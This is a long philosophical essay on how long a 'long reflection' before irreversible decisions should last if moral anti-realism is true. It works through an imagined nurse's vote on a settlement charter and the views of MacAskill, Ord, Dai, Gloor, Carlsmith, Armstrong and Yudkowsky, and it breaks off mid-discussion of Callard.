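# How long a period of reflection people's present wishes support

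## The question and the ideas it rests on

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what to aim for before it takes steps it cannot undo. The philosopher William MacAskill set out the idea in a January 2018 interview, which Wiblin and Harris published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). Writers have since estimated its length at anywhere from a few weeks to millions of years.

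Suppose officials ask Ruth, a fifty-year-old nurse, to vote on a permanent charter governing what settlers on other planets may do to people, animals and the places they find. Ruth declines to vote yet, saying she wants to "think more before anything is settled". Her answer is sensible, but she has no idea how long she needs. A weekend would count as thinking more, and so would a year's leave, the rest of her life, or a process that her great-grandchildren finish.

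### The terms

Ruth has ordinary preferences about the charter, such as a leaning towards letting the settlers farm animals. She also has a meta-preference, which is a preference about her own preferences. She wants them to be good, or at least to have examined them properly. MacAskill gave a starker case in a second interview of 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. A friend who watches him rob a shop every morning to buy heroin could conclude that he likes heroin and buy him some, but a better friend would ask what he would want himself to want. Meta-preferences can also be conservative. A believer's wish to keep her faith is one, and it gives her a reason to avoid some kinds of reflection.

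Reflection here means the thinking, learning and experience through which a person or society revises its values. The definition includes experience because people's values change when they raise children or lose a job, as well as when they hear arguments.

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change some set of values or institutions anymore. Ruth's charter would be an example. The usual worry is that mistakes will become permanent. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) points out that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that if people did so today, they might take factory farming.

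Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral truths hold independently of what anyone cares about. Moral realists think some do. If the anti-realists are right, Ruth can still be mistaken about many things, including what animals feel, what the charter would lead to and what she herself cares about most. But she cannot miss a moral fact that is independent of what anyone cares about, because there are no such facts.

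### Why anti-realism changes the question

A moral realist sees reflection as a search for the correct moral view, which ends when someone finds it. MacAskill, who is sympathetic to realism, told the Future of Life Institute that humanity should put itself in a position to take as long as it needs to learn what is right. He also said that well-informed people with a vast amount of time should converge on the correct moral view, and that if they did not, he would be more inclined to doubt that there was any fact to find. A realist cannot say in advance how many years the search will take, but the number depends on how hard the question is, not on how long people want to keep looking.

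The realist's rule is to reflect until we find the moral truth, but MacAskill doubts that even a very long deliberation would end in certainty about one moral view. If he is right, the rule becomes to reflect until we are sure enough about which moral view is true, and somebody has to decide how sure is enough.

An anti-realist thinks no moral truth exists apart from what people care about, so another year of reflection can be worth having only because of something that somebody cares about. Ruth would hate to find at seventy that she had voted thoughtlessly, and her wish to avoid that is a real reason to wait. It is also the only measure of when she has waited long enough, since once she has what she wanted from reflection, more of it does nothing for her. But she wants other things too, such as a home for her grandchildren, which she might lose if the delay is long. The anti-realist therefore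 has to ask how much reflection would satisfy the people who want it, and what they would give up to get it.

If Ruth's neighbours were perfectly content with their values and had no wish to examine them, an anti-realist would have little reason to make them reflect, except to correct their factual mistakes, though a realist might think those neighbours needed reflection most.

*For A Deep Reflection* argues that the case for reflecting does not depend on realism, because someone can believe that careful thought is the best way to make the universe beautiful without believing that beauty is objective. That seems right, and it gives anti-realists a reason to reflect before large decisions, but it does not give anyone a way to tell when to stop reflecting.

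An anti-realist might try to recover a finish line by using idealized values, meaning what someone would value after reflecting under very good conditions. Ruth should then keep reflecting until she reaches hers. But Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in holding that no procedure for idealizing a person has a privileged claim, and different procedures may give different results. Twenty years of meditation might lead Ruth to see the world as perfect and leave it alone, while twenty years of moral philosophy might make her want to rebuild it. MacAskill similarly calls his own preferences incomplete and probably contradictory, so that most of the difficulty lies in how to tidy them up. Somebody has to pick the procedure, and for an anti-realist only people's wishes can guide that choice, so the finish line still depends on the wishes it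 was supposed to replace.

Someone who gives realism a fair chance of being true has an extra reason to keep looking for the truth. MacAskill argues that if nothing matters, then it does not matter that nothing matters, so one may as well act as though something does. This argument works against nihilism, the view that no choice is better than any other, but it does not apply to a convinced anti-realist of the kind described here. She thinks that plenty of things matter, to her and to other people, and she could lose some of them by spending a thousand years searching for a truth that does not exist.

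### What Ruth might mean

When Ruth tells the officials that she wants to reflect, she could be expressing any of three wishes, which have very different implications for how long she should reflect.

She may want to decide well. She is uneasy about the farm animals and knows little about what they feel, so she wants to read, visit a farm, hear out people who disagree with her and then make up her mind. This wish is satiable, meaning that a finite amount of the thing wanted fully satisfies it. It might take her a month or five years, but eventually she can vote with a clear conscience. MacAskill had something like this in mind in a passage that MichaelA (2020) reproduces in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He compared humanity with a person who reflects on her values before choosing a career, a choice that people do eventually make.

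Ruth may want to keep growing. At fifty she cares about things she could not have understood at twenty, mostly because of nursing, and she would like that to go on. Past growth does not satisfy this wish, just as having had many good conversations does not make a person content never to have another. The wish may therefore be impossible to satisfy fully, though she might eventually tire of growing, and nobody has lived long enough to find out. Even if the wish is endless, she need not want the charter left open for ever. She could take up the cello or lose her faith under a charter that voters fixed long ago, provided it left her room to do so. Her wish to keep growing would give her a reason to want the decision delayed for ever only if making it would get in the way of that growth.

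Ruth may instead want a wiser version of herself to cast the vote, because she distrusts her present judgment. This wish doesn't imply any particular length of reflection. At sixty she may still distrust her judgment and defer again. But if an AI system could work out today what the wiser Ruth would choose, deferring might take an afternoon. Torges objects that deferring only moves the problem, because Ruth would still have to use her present judgment to choose which system, or which of her possible later selves, to trust.

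It helps to tell these wishes apart if we imagine offering Ruth a sealed envelope that contains the vote she would cast after twenty more years of reflection, with her reasons. If she wants to decide well, she will read it with interest and may be ready to vote much sooner. If she wants to grow, the envelope is nearly useless to her, because she wanted the twenty years. If she wants to defer, she can post it unopened. Even if she reads it, she may be disappointed. As Torges argues, learning that one would come to hold a value does not make one hold it, and a strange enough vote would leave Ruth where she started. Most people presumably have a mixture of these wishes.

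### Years, people and decisions

"Ten thousand years of reflection" could refer to calendar time, meaning the time that passes in the outside world, or to the amount of thinking that gets done. MacAskill's first proposal, 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, comes to 100 trillion person-years of debate. If the thinking is what matters, more minds or faster ones can do it in less calendar time. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one would get through 10,000 years of thought in ten. Experiences like a childhood or a long marriage are harder to shorten, and if Ruth wants to grow through them, faster thinking gives her little of what she asked for.

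A society's reflection also differs from a person's. Ten thousand years is some 400 generations, so Ruth would see only the very beginning, and other people, with other values, would finish the reflection. In the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues describe this problem in economists' terms. A planner can gain by leaving an irreversible decision to better-informed successors, but the successors may not want what the planner wanted. A realist can hope that such drift is progress towards the truth. For an anti-realist, whether the drift is acceptable depends on the meta-preferences of those who hand the decision over, such as whether Ruth wants her great-grandchildren to share her values or find their own.

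Postponing a decision is different from keeping it reversible. Ruth can refuse to vote on the charter, or she can vote for a charter that the settlers are free to amend. Proposals for a long reflection lean towards postponement. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) describes a plan under which mankind avoids irreversible decisions for a long period while it tries to work out what to do. But postponing can itself close off options. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* entry reports Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson's objection that, to remove nearly all risk of catastrophe beforehand, humanity would have to make large and irreversible decisions about space, world government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions it meant to reflect on.

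People need not finish reflecting before they take a step they can undo. For a related reason, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred 2024), doubts that reflection has to be a distinct phase. It might continue into the deep future and take up new, perhaps local, questions as they arise. The length that matters would then be how long each decision has to stay open.

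### The lengths on offer

Most of the published figures come from a small group of writers. Besides MacAskill and the Oxford institute, the group includes the philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, and Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) describes a future in which humanity halts technological progress before colonizing space and uses the pause to solve philosophical problems.

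| Date | Source | Proposed length |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | MacAskill, in Wiblin and Harris | 10,000 years; also "tens of thousands" |
| September 2018 | MacAskill, to the Future of Life Institute | perhaps a million years |
| February 2019 | Dai | thousands or millions of years |
| 2019, with later revisions | Greaves and colleagues | perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| 2020 | Ord, as the EA Forum Wiki quotes him | "centuries (or more)" |
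| July 2026 | *For A Deep Reflection* | perhaps a few years, with AI |
| November 2026 | other thinkers, on the impression of Torges | weeks or months |

These estimates are not independent. MacAskill supplied the first two and is one of the agenda's authors, and Dai thought the idea of thousands or millions of years had come from MacAskill's January interview. Their authors also did not present them as results. The Oxford agenda leaves open whether a long reflection would be warranted at all. In the discussion below the post, Dai thought it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred years, and added that for strategy this hardly differs from thousands or millions. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has since explained that the proposal was never meant to be very exact.

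The early estimates rest mostly on the proportion of the available time spent reflecting. MacAskill reasoned that ten thousand years is nothing beside a future of billions of years. In the career passage that MichaelA reproduces, Robert Wiblin suggests that a person should reflect for "at least a few minutes", or 0.1 per cent of the whole time, and MacAskill replies that a few minutes for a person corresponds to tens of thousands of years for a civilization. The comparison gives very different results depending on which of Wiblin's two figures one uses, and neither result is tens of thousands of years. Five minutes is about one part in eight million of an eighty-year life, and the same share of a billion years is roughly 120 years. A share of 0.1 per cent would be a million years.

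By 2026, the proposed lengths of reflection had fallen because AI was expected to help. MacAskill now writes of viatopia, his name for a society that is on track for a near-best future without having fixed what that future is. Torges quotes a description of viatopia which allows that, with superintelligent AI doing much of the thinking, reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time". On an anti-realist view, the length has to come from what someone like Ruth wants out of reflection. Neither the old figures, which were based on the size of the future, nor the new ones, which are based on the speed of machines, start from that.

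## The case for years or decades

Suppose Ruth gives herself ten years to reflect. She reads, works on a farm for a summer and argues with her neighbours, and at sixty she votes for a permanent charter. Arguably, she has had what she asked for. If her reflection has to end in a decision, she must stop at some point, and on an anti-realist view no fact outside her determines when. The longer she reflects, the more likely that the person who finally votes will no longer speak for the woman who asked for time. So ten or thirty years might serve her wishes better than a thousand.

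Most of the premises come from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism. None of them draws this conclusion or proposes a length in years. "Years or decades" is an inference from their views on how reflection works, and the step from those views to a number is the weakest part of the inference.

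### Why reflection has to narrow

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which is what a person has at her disposal, and a strategy, which is how she uses it. His favourite environment is something like a comfortable house by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser, conversations with simulated historical figures, and virtual-reality experiments in which copies of the person live other lives and report back. At the end, the person has to give the adviser a precise statement of what she values.

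Reflection strategies range from conservative to open-minded. Someone with a conservative strategy already has convictions, which are opinions she tries to keep from drifting, and reflects to fill in the gaps between them. Someone with an open-minded strategy puts off forming convictions and tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view. Gloor thinks hardly anyone should adopt either extreme.

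Nobody can stay fully open-minded in a procedure that has to produce an answer. In her first year, Ruth can let any good book change her view of farm animals. If she is still as easily swayed in her tenth year, her vote will depend on which book she read last. To support a clause sincerely, she has to start treating some questions as settled. Gloor concludes that reflection must become more conservative as it nears its end.

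A moral realist knows to make that change when she can see the right answer. Gloor thinks realism is probably false, and that anti-realists have no such signal because their values may be under-defined. A person's values are under-defined if even all the facts about her don't single out one set of values as hers. Suppose Ruth would forbid animal farming if she read philosophy before working on the farm, but would allow it if she worked on the farm first. Then there are two answers to what Ruth would conclude on reflection, and she can't find out which is correct by reflecting for another ten years. Gloor compares this to athletic fitness. Marathon runners and sprinters are both fit, and someone who wants to be fit can pick one kind or stay undecided, but she can't settle the choice by studying the concept of fitness for longer.

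Gloor also argues that no moment for forming convictions is best for everyone. Setting up the reflection already takes judgment. Ruth has to decide whether to reflect alone, which may make her lonely, or with friends, whose sympathies will influence her, and whether she would trust a version of herself with new kinds of emotion. If she is competent to make these decisions at fifty, she may also be competent to settle some moral questions then. Long reflection in strange surroundings also has dangers, because a person might spend centuries in simulated pleasures and forget what she came for. People with strong convictions can lose something they value by reopening them, so a believer who wants to keep her faith may prefer a short reflection to a long one.

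In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could safely form moral convictions while confused about things like consciousness, and preferred to wait for technology that makes people more intelligent. Gloor replied that having a conviction means little more than being very confident that you won't change your mind, and that you can still listen to others. He saw no point in waiting to decide how much of your life to give to other people, because the question is urgent and doesn't depend on future technology. But he agreed that people like Dai and himself should defer on consciousness. This is awkward for Ruth, because many of her doubts about the charter concern what animals feel. After ten years, she might know how she wants settlers to treat creatures that suffer but still not know which creatures suffer.

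### Who has the authority to stop

Carlsmith argues, in a passage Gloor quotes with approval, that hypothetical selves cannot tell a person what to value "unless you choose to let them". On this view, Ruth need not let a later, better-informed self decide for her, though she might feel that it should. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirrors, and warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he went through the changes that produced this being, but that is one more fact for him to respond to, and he may still choose the puppies.

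Carlsmith also notices that no amount of reflection feels like enough. If he defines what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, he immediately wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number. Carlsmith is criticizing a definition of value, not proposing a timetable, but anyone who hopes that extra years will make it safe to stop has the same problem. After a thousand years, Ruth could still ask whether another thousand would change her mind. To vote at all, she will have to stop with that question still open, and she can do that as well at sixty as at any later age.

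This shows only that Ruth is permitted to stop early, not that she should. If authority is hers to give, she can give it to herself at ninety, or to her great-grandchildren. Carlsmith allows that deferring can be sensible, since a person's possible later selves might disagree about a great deal and still agree that some of her present plans are foolish. A commenter in *The Long (Self-)Correction* is more doubtful, and suspects that even an anti-realist who cares only about being ethical by her own standards would get something substantially different from what she means by "ethics" if she ran her favourite reflection process. If that is right, Ruth has a reason to stay close enough to her starting point to notice if this happens.

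### How far present wishes reach

Armstrong proposes to build a person's values from the person who exists now. His scheme, condensed in *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, is for an AI that has to act on someone's behalf. The AI studies how the person inwardly models the value of different actions and events. Each comparison she makes, such as Ruth's thought that a farmyard is nicer than an empty field, is a partial preference with a certain strength. The AI may ask short hypothetical questions to bring out preferences she has not yet formed, provided the questions don't change her much. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to unfamiliar situations, and adds them up according to their weights. If a preference rests on a factual mistake, the AI removes or qualifies it.

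Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. Suppose Ruth's fondness for traditional farming has a weight of 5 and her sympathy for animals a weight of 4. From those weights alone, the AI would conclude that she wants the charter to allow farming. But she also wants to be kinder than she is. If that wish is strong enough to raise her sympathy by half, to 6, the AI will conclude that she wants the charter to forbid farming. If the wish is faint and raises her sympathy only to 4.5, the AI will still conclude that she wants to allow it. Her values therefore change only as much as she wants them to today.

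The scheme needs almost no calendar time, so on its own it would favour a reflection much shorter than ten years. The case for years or decades relies only on the scheme's principle that what a person endorses now limits how far her values should change. One of Armstrong's reasons for this principle is that when people think for a very long time, their values may drift, or change at random until they happen to settle.

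Armstrong's scheme suits Ruth's wish to decide well better than her wish to grow. He acknowledges that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and he asks how a process could allow for this without letting their values drift at random. He suggests that people might give up some of what they now want to stay able to change, but he leaves the details open. He is also wary of the wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing, since it would undo his limits on what the AI may present to a person. But that wish is close to what Ruth means when she says she wants to think more, so if the scheme discounts it, one of the present wishes the scheme was meant to respect is left out.

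Dai doubted that most people's meta-preferences were sound enough to rely on so heavily. He would worry less about applying the scheme to someone like MacAskill, but thought many people's meta-preferences were "seemingly terrible". Someone who has never considered how to weigh a feeling against an argument will give a poorly thought-out answer when asked which of her values she endorses, and the AI would then fix her values based on that answer. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to ordinary preferences and less to meta-preferences. He was also working on the problem of meta-preferences that people hold confidently but in ignorance.

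Dai was partly worried that people would miss a moral truth, and a convinced anti-realist can ignore that worry. The rest of Dai's objection applies to Ruth. At fifty she has thought little about how to judge her own values, and Armstrong's reply would have the AI rely more on her ordinary leanings, which made her uneasy to begin with. She would do better to spend some years forming meta-preferences she is willing to rely on. Dai did not intend the objection this way, but it is a good reason to prefer ten years of reflection to ten minutes.

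A wish for centuries of reflection is not obviously a reason to prefer a thousand years. Dai told Armstrong that hundreds of years of safe debate, ending in consensus, could establish that moral realism is true. Armstrong answered that his scheme could easily include a wish to follow the result, and would give it a large role, but he doubted that this wish was strong enough to outweigh everything else Dai cared about. The same may be true of other people who say they want centuries, since they usually want many other things as well.

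### When the later self no longer speaks for the earlier one

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's version of a person's idealized values, and he defined three rough measures of how far to trust it.

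Spread is how unpredictable the later wish is. If Ruth's vote in ten years depends on which of two neighbours she happens to befriend, it has a lot of spread. Muddle is how far the later wish contradicts itself. Ruth's would be muddled if she were going to resent both a charter that allowed farming and one that forbade it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the later wish to the present person, and how shaky the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find the later wish incomprehensible.

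Yudkowsky wanted distance from our present selves to weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". He considered an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He could imagine handing the world over to a will he did not understand, but he would want a reason he did understand. Without one, he wrote, "it is hard for me to remember why I care".

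An anti-realist should take that remark seriously, because she cannot hope that an incomprehensible successor has found the moral truth. Ruth would need some connection between the successor's wishes and her own, and she may not be able to find one. *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* raises the same difficulty for whole societies. Both a future in which unfriendly machines had replaced humanity and one in which humanity had spent a million years growing would look meaningless to us. The author asks whether we would still have reason to strive for the second.

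Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, tells a story about how a person could arrive, by steps he approves of at the time, at values that would have horrified him at the start. Armstrong wants to be more altruistic. Once he is, he decides to care equally about all sentient creatures. A later version of him finds the boundary of sentience unclear and extends his care to all living things, and the next version includes everything worthwhile. The last version values rocks too, and is ready to destroy all life to protect them.

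In a comment on the story, Gloor replied that the first Armstrong gets no vote on the outcome until he has gone through the arguments. He pictured an eighteenth-century white man who refuses rights to black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Another commenter imagined children who foresee that they will come to care more about work and less about play, and so set out to solve the problem of growing up.

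Gloor's reply seems right when each step rests on reasons that the first person would accept if he heard them. It is much weaker when the steps come from company, mood or the order in which he read things. Armstrong suggested one way to notice the difference. If ten trillion different starting points all led to one of a thousand end points, he would conclude that the procedure was flawed, because the result would depend more on the procedure than on the people who entered it. As another commenter objected, a good procedure may also have few end points. But an anti-realist has some reason to worry about a reflection so long that almost nothing about Ruth affects where it ends.

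More years of reflection leave more room for distance to build up, but time alone doesn't determine distance. A religious conversion could take Ruth a long way in a week, and a monk might pray for fifty years and stay close to where he began. More years may also make it harder for a group to agree, since *CEV* says that coherence between people becomes harder to find the further one extrapolates them.

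### From the premises to a number

Nothing so far picks out decades in particular. Two facts about human lives do so, roughly.

The lower limit depends on how long it takes to gain experience. Ruth could hear most of the existing arguments about animal farming in a few months, but in that time she could not raise a child, change careers, or find out whether her new opinions last through a bad winter. One commenter on Armstrong's story observed that many of a person's values come from experience, and that people can extrapolate only so far about experiences they have not had. Ruth needs years if she wants her vote to reflect that kind of learning.

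Human lifespans set the upper limit. In thirty or forty years, many of the people who asked for time to reflect will still be alive to give their answer, remember how they reached it, and object if they think they have gone wrong. In two hundred years they will all be dead, unless medicine changes that. Ruth wants to make her own decision well, and nobody can do that for her after she has died.

To explain how one might improve a person's judgment, Yudkowsky gave the examples of having her think for a year and having her grow up for fifty years. He meant these only as illustrations, but people tend to think on this scale when they picture someone becoming wiser while remaining herself.

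The figure is approximate. An eighty-year-old voter may not live another ten years, and a twenty-year-old may want to reflect for forty. If people come to live for centuries, the upper limit will rise. The figure also doesn't support a long reflection that later generations finish, unless Ruth cares as much about their deciding well as about deciding well herself, which she very well might.

### Satisfied or tired

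Suppose Ruth says at sixty that she is content to vote. She may have got what she wanted, or she may be sick of the subject. Gloor lists "impulsively deciding to lock in specific values to be done with it" among the ways reflection can fail.

Ruth's contentment doesn't show that she has reflected enough, because some people are content from the start. A neighbour who has never heard a serious objection to animal farming may be ready to vote in the first week. But Ruth, unlike him, wanted to examine her values. If she stops before doing that, she fails by her own standard, even if she feels content.

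Ruth could test in several ways whether she is satisfied or just tired. She could take a year off and see whether the old unease returns once she has rested. She could ask a friend to find the best argument she has not yet heard. She is probably tired if she dreads the argument because it might reopen the question, and closer to satisfied if she is curious about it but doubts it will change her vote. Gloor offers a more demanding test. He thinks someone has good reason to form convictions early if she cannot help having them and understands the alternatives well enough to pass for a believer in them. If Ruth could write a defence of animal farming that farmers thought one of them had written, and do the same for animal-rights campaigners with their view, fatigue would be a poor explanation of her opinion.

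Gloor also warns of the opposite error, in which some people keep deferring because their moral choices still feel arbitrary and they expect more reflection to remove the feeling. He thinks the feeling may never go away unless they practise forming views of their own. For these people, neither unease nor contentment is a reliable sign of whether they have reflected enough.

Tiredness can still be a respectable reason to stop. Ruth's time is limited, and if the charter has ruined her sleep for ten years, she may reasonably decide to vote and take up the cello. But she should admit that she is giving up part of one wish to satisfy others. If most people stop because they are tired, the case for bounded reflection is weaker, because it depends on how unpleasant reflection is, and someone could make reflection more pleasant.

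### The mistake the wish was meant to prevent

The harder objection is that Ruth asked for time because she feared making a mistake permanent, yet she proposes to make something permanent after ten years. A similar woman drafting a charter for new colonies in 1790 might well have kept slavery after ten years of careful thought, and been content with the result.

Gloor points out in a footnote that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham was already arguing in the late eighteenth century for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery, and the legalization of homosexual acts, which makes moral progress since then look less impressive. Bentham got most of the way to views that many people hold today in a single lifetime of thought. His example is encouraging about what decades of reflection can achieve, but much less so about their usual result, since most of his contemporaries had the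 same decades and did not reach his conclusions.

Defenders of bounded reflection can distinguish between two things that might go wrong. The woman of 1790 may have believed falsehoods about the people she was willing to enslave, or never have listened to one of them. She could have recognized such a mistake, at what Yudkowsky would call a short or medium distance. She might also simply have disliked what later generations came to want. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, with even most abolitionists recoiling from interracial marriage, and asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. An anti-realist cannot say that the future is always right in such cases, or that a decision is safe merely because the people who made it were satisfied with it.

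The principle that present endorsement should limit change makes this worse. One commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* proposed letting a person's values move only two or three steps from where they began. A stricter rule would require people to approve the outcome in advance, and the commenter noticed that a profound racist would then never accept one in which he was no longer racist. Armstrong similarly says that his own scheme corrects people who are wrong about the facts but leaves evil people evil. Ruth is not evil, but she is probably mistaken about something, and like most people she is likely to underestimate how much she would change if she kept reflecting. People most need a long reflection to correct the mistakes they would still be content with after a short one.

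How serious this is depends on what the charter does. By Yudkowsky's rule, Ruth should give more weight to the possible objections of distant successors than to their possible commands. After ten years she has a much better case for permanently forbidding settlers to wipe out a species than for permanently requiring them to farm one. If she is wrong about the ban, later people will still have the animals. A permanent ban can also be a mistake, and the people who live under it may have reasons to object that Ruth never considered.

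The charter also binds people who took no part in the reflection. Ten years may be all the reflection Ruth wanted, but a settler born when she is ninety gets no benefit from it and may also want time to think before anything is decided. If Ruth cares about that wish, as many people would, her own readiness to vote is not enough to justify a charter that nobody can amend.

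## The case for reflection without a fixed end

Ten years of reflection might be enough for Ruth. Other people would refuse to name any number, for one of two reasons. They may think that people have been wrong about morality so often, and that the coming decisions are so large, that nobody should decide until they are confident, however long that takes. Or they may want to keep growing, and see no point at which they would have grown enough. Both reasons lead people to say "not yet", but those who fear a mistake would stop reflecting once they were confident, while those who want to grow may never have a reason to stop.

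### The argument from past mistakes

In the January 2018 interview that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill points out that Aristotle defended slavery even though he was brilliant and morally serious, and argues that we probably hold views our descendants will find just as abominable. Wiblin and Harris add the example of Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy who thought women had no place in civil society. MacAskill concludes that we should try to learn more about morality and keep our options open in the meantime.

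In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes a plan with three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described the reflection as a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while many got on with other projects. Humanity could act before the reflection was complete, provided it was "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of its aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step.

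The argument has four premises. Thoughtful people in the past were confidently and badly wrong, and we are probably no better placed. Some decisions ahead, such as how to settle other planets, will be irreversible and will affect enormous numbers of people. Further reflection would improve those decisions. And humanity's future is so long that delay would lose little of it. In a comment on Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord wrote that thousands of years of reflection would be ideal, and that millions is the upper limit before humanity starts to lose an appreciable fraction of its future.

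An anti-realist can still say that Aristotle was wrong by his own standards. According to MacAskill, he justified slavery as a precondition for some people having good things in life. Donald Hobson, a commenter on MichaelA's collection, thought Aristotle would probably have preferred modern production lines if someone had shown them to him. Aristotle did write in the *Politics* that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. (He also thought that some people were slaves by nature, but that belief too was open to correction by the facts.)

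But a Viking who knew exactly how his victims felt might still have gone on raiding, and an anti-realist can't call that a mistake. She will therefore count fewer mistakes in history than a realist does, but still plenty, and Ruth can't easily tell which of her own convictions rest on something false. The premise about irreversible decisions doesn't depend on moral truth, so it needs no such adjustment.

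An anti-realist will have the most trouble with the premise that more reflection helps. Ord is optimistic because he thinks people have made dramatic moral progress over three thousand years, often when very few were free to think about such things. But any society that looks back at how its values developed will see improvement. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on Ord's book, makes the related point that without some prior moral knowledge, we can detect moral change but not moral progress. A commenter on Dai's essay argued that the rich no longer need slaves because they have machines and can pay for help, and that the way most people treat animals suggests their underlying values have changed little. If that is right, another thousand years of thinking might add less than Ord hopes.

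People often misjudge how they will like things they have not tried, and even an anti-realist can accept this more modest reason for caution. Another commenter imagined a teenager who is sure that she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and finds in her first month of work that she hates it. A civilization that filled the universe with its favourite kind of happiness might make the same mistake and leave nobody to notice it. This risk is a better reason for small trials than for long thought. The teenager would have learned more from a week in a hospital than from another year of thinking about medicine, and the commenter suggested that society take a small step, see what happens and then deliberate about the next one.

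Whether delay is a small sacrifice depends on whose point of view we take. Ord asks his readers to take humanity's, as if it were a single agent. A thousand years is a short pause from that point of view, but about twelve lifetimes for the people living through it. An anti-realist should adopt humanity's point of view only to the extent that she or others actually care about the future in that way.

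Ord leaves room for anti-realism. He wants humanity to find the true answer about the best future, if moral questions have true answers. Otherwise, he wants the answer that people would converge on under ideal reflection or, if they wouldn't converge, the best conciliation between the remaining views. In a note he discusses dividing the galaxies among those views. But a conciliation is partly a bargain, and people can strike a bargain once they know roughly what each side wants, before they finish thinking. So an anti-realist who doubts that people would converge has less reason than Ord to wait thousands of years.

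### Flaws that more thinking may not fix

Dai's argument for a long period begins with philosophy in general. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he says that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many hard philosophical questions. People could solve them in advance and program the answers into AI, work out how philosophical reasoning works and program that in, or have AI learn such reasoning from humans. Other people suggested two more options, the pause of thousands or millions of years and AI systems that follow and protect their users until enough of those users have got the philosophy right. Dai thinks each of these routes is likely to go wrong.

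A commenter asked whether humanity has to solve these problems fully or only well enough for a pretty good future, such as one in which our descendants live happy lives. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way, but didn't want to rely on it. The question matters even more for an anti-realist, for whom only people's wishes determine what counts as good enough. Many of Dai's questions can wait until after the charter if Ruth would be content with happy descendants, but not if she couldn't bear to have missed something enormous.

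By the time he wrote *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai thought the phrase "long reflection" made the problem sound too easy, as if people merely needed more time to think. He lists eight human flaws, including that people are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad, treat morality as a status game, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. He expects that fixing these flaws will take a long time and may not succeed. His main hope is that people have somehow made progress on such flaws before, and might continue if nobody gains the power to derail that progress permanently.

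An anti-realist can accept most of this list. If a flatterer can talk Ruth into a clause she will hate once the flattery wears off, she has a reason to wait that has nothing to do with moral truth. An anti-realist has more reason to question the first item, that people lack a workable moral framework. One commenter argued that moral theories are rough summaries of the rules that helped groups to survive, not failed attempts to describe something real. He would replace several of the flaws Dai lists with specific questions to answer before doing anything irreversible, and he expected his list to be much shorter. If he is right, the period of reflection might be much shorter too.

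Dai's argument also makes it hard to know when to stop. Another commenter asked how we will know when humans are safe, and suspected that the answer was never, which would make the proposal unworkable. Overconfidence is one of the flaws on the list, and Dai worries that it might lead a society to end the process early. People's claim to be ready is therefore poor evidence that they are, and by that standard there might never be a good time to sign anything.

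Ord's standard avoids this because it applies to one decision at a time. Ruth can be a poor judge of most things and still have good reason to think that the settlers should not exterminate a species. Her successors might need two centuries to decide how to treat digital minds. The argument from past mistakes therefore supports leaving the date open for a limited number of irreversible decisions, though each wait is supposed to end.

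### The wish to grow

Some people would want to keep changing even if they were sure they had made no mistakes. The American philosopher John Dewey wrote in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920) that "growth itself is the only moral 'end'". He thought of honesty, health and learning as directions in which a person's experience can improve, rather than as possessions to acquire. One objection is that a burglar can also grow, by becoming an expert at burglary. Dewey replied in *Experience and Education* (1938) that we have to ask whether growth in one direction promotes or prevents further growth in general.

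Ruth only has to want growth, not agree that it is the only end. But wanting values one doesn't have yet is odd, and the philosopher Agnes Callard tries to explain how it is possible in *Aspiration* (2018). A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that there is more in classical music than she can hear. She can't say what it is, because if she could, she would already hear it. She may have to promise herself chocolate to stay attentive. Callard says the student acts on proleptic reasons, which anticipate a value she has only partly grasped. Callard contrasts her with an ambitious person, who already knows what she sees in a goal such as wealth or fame.

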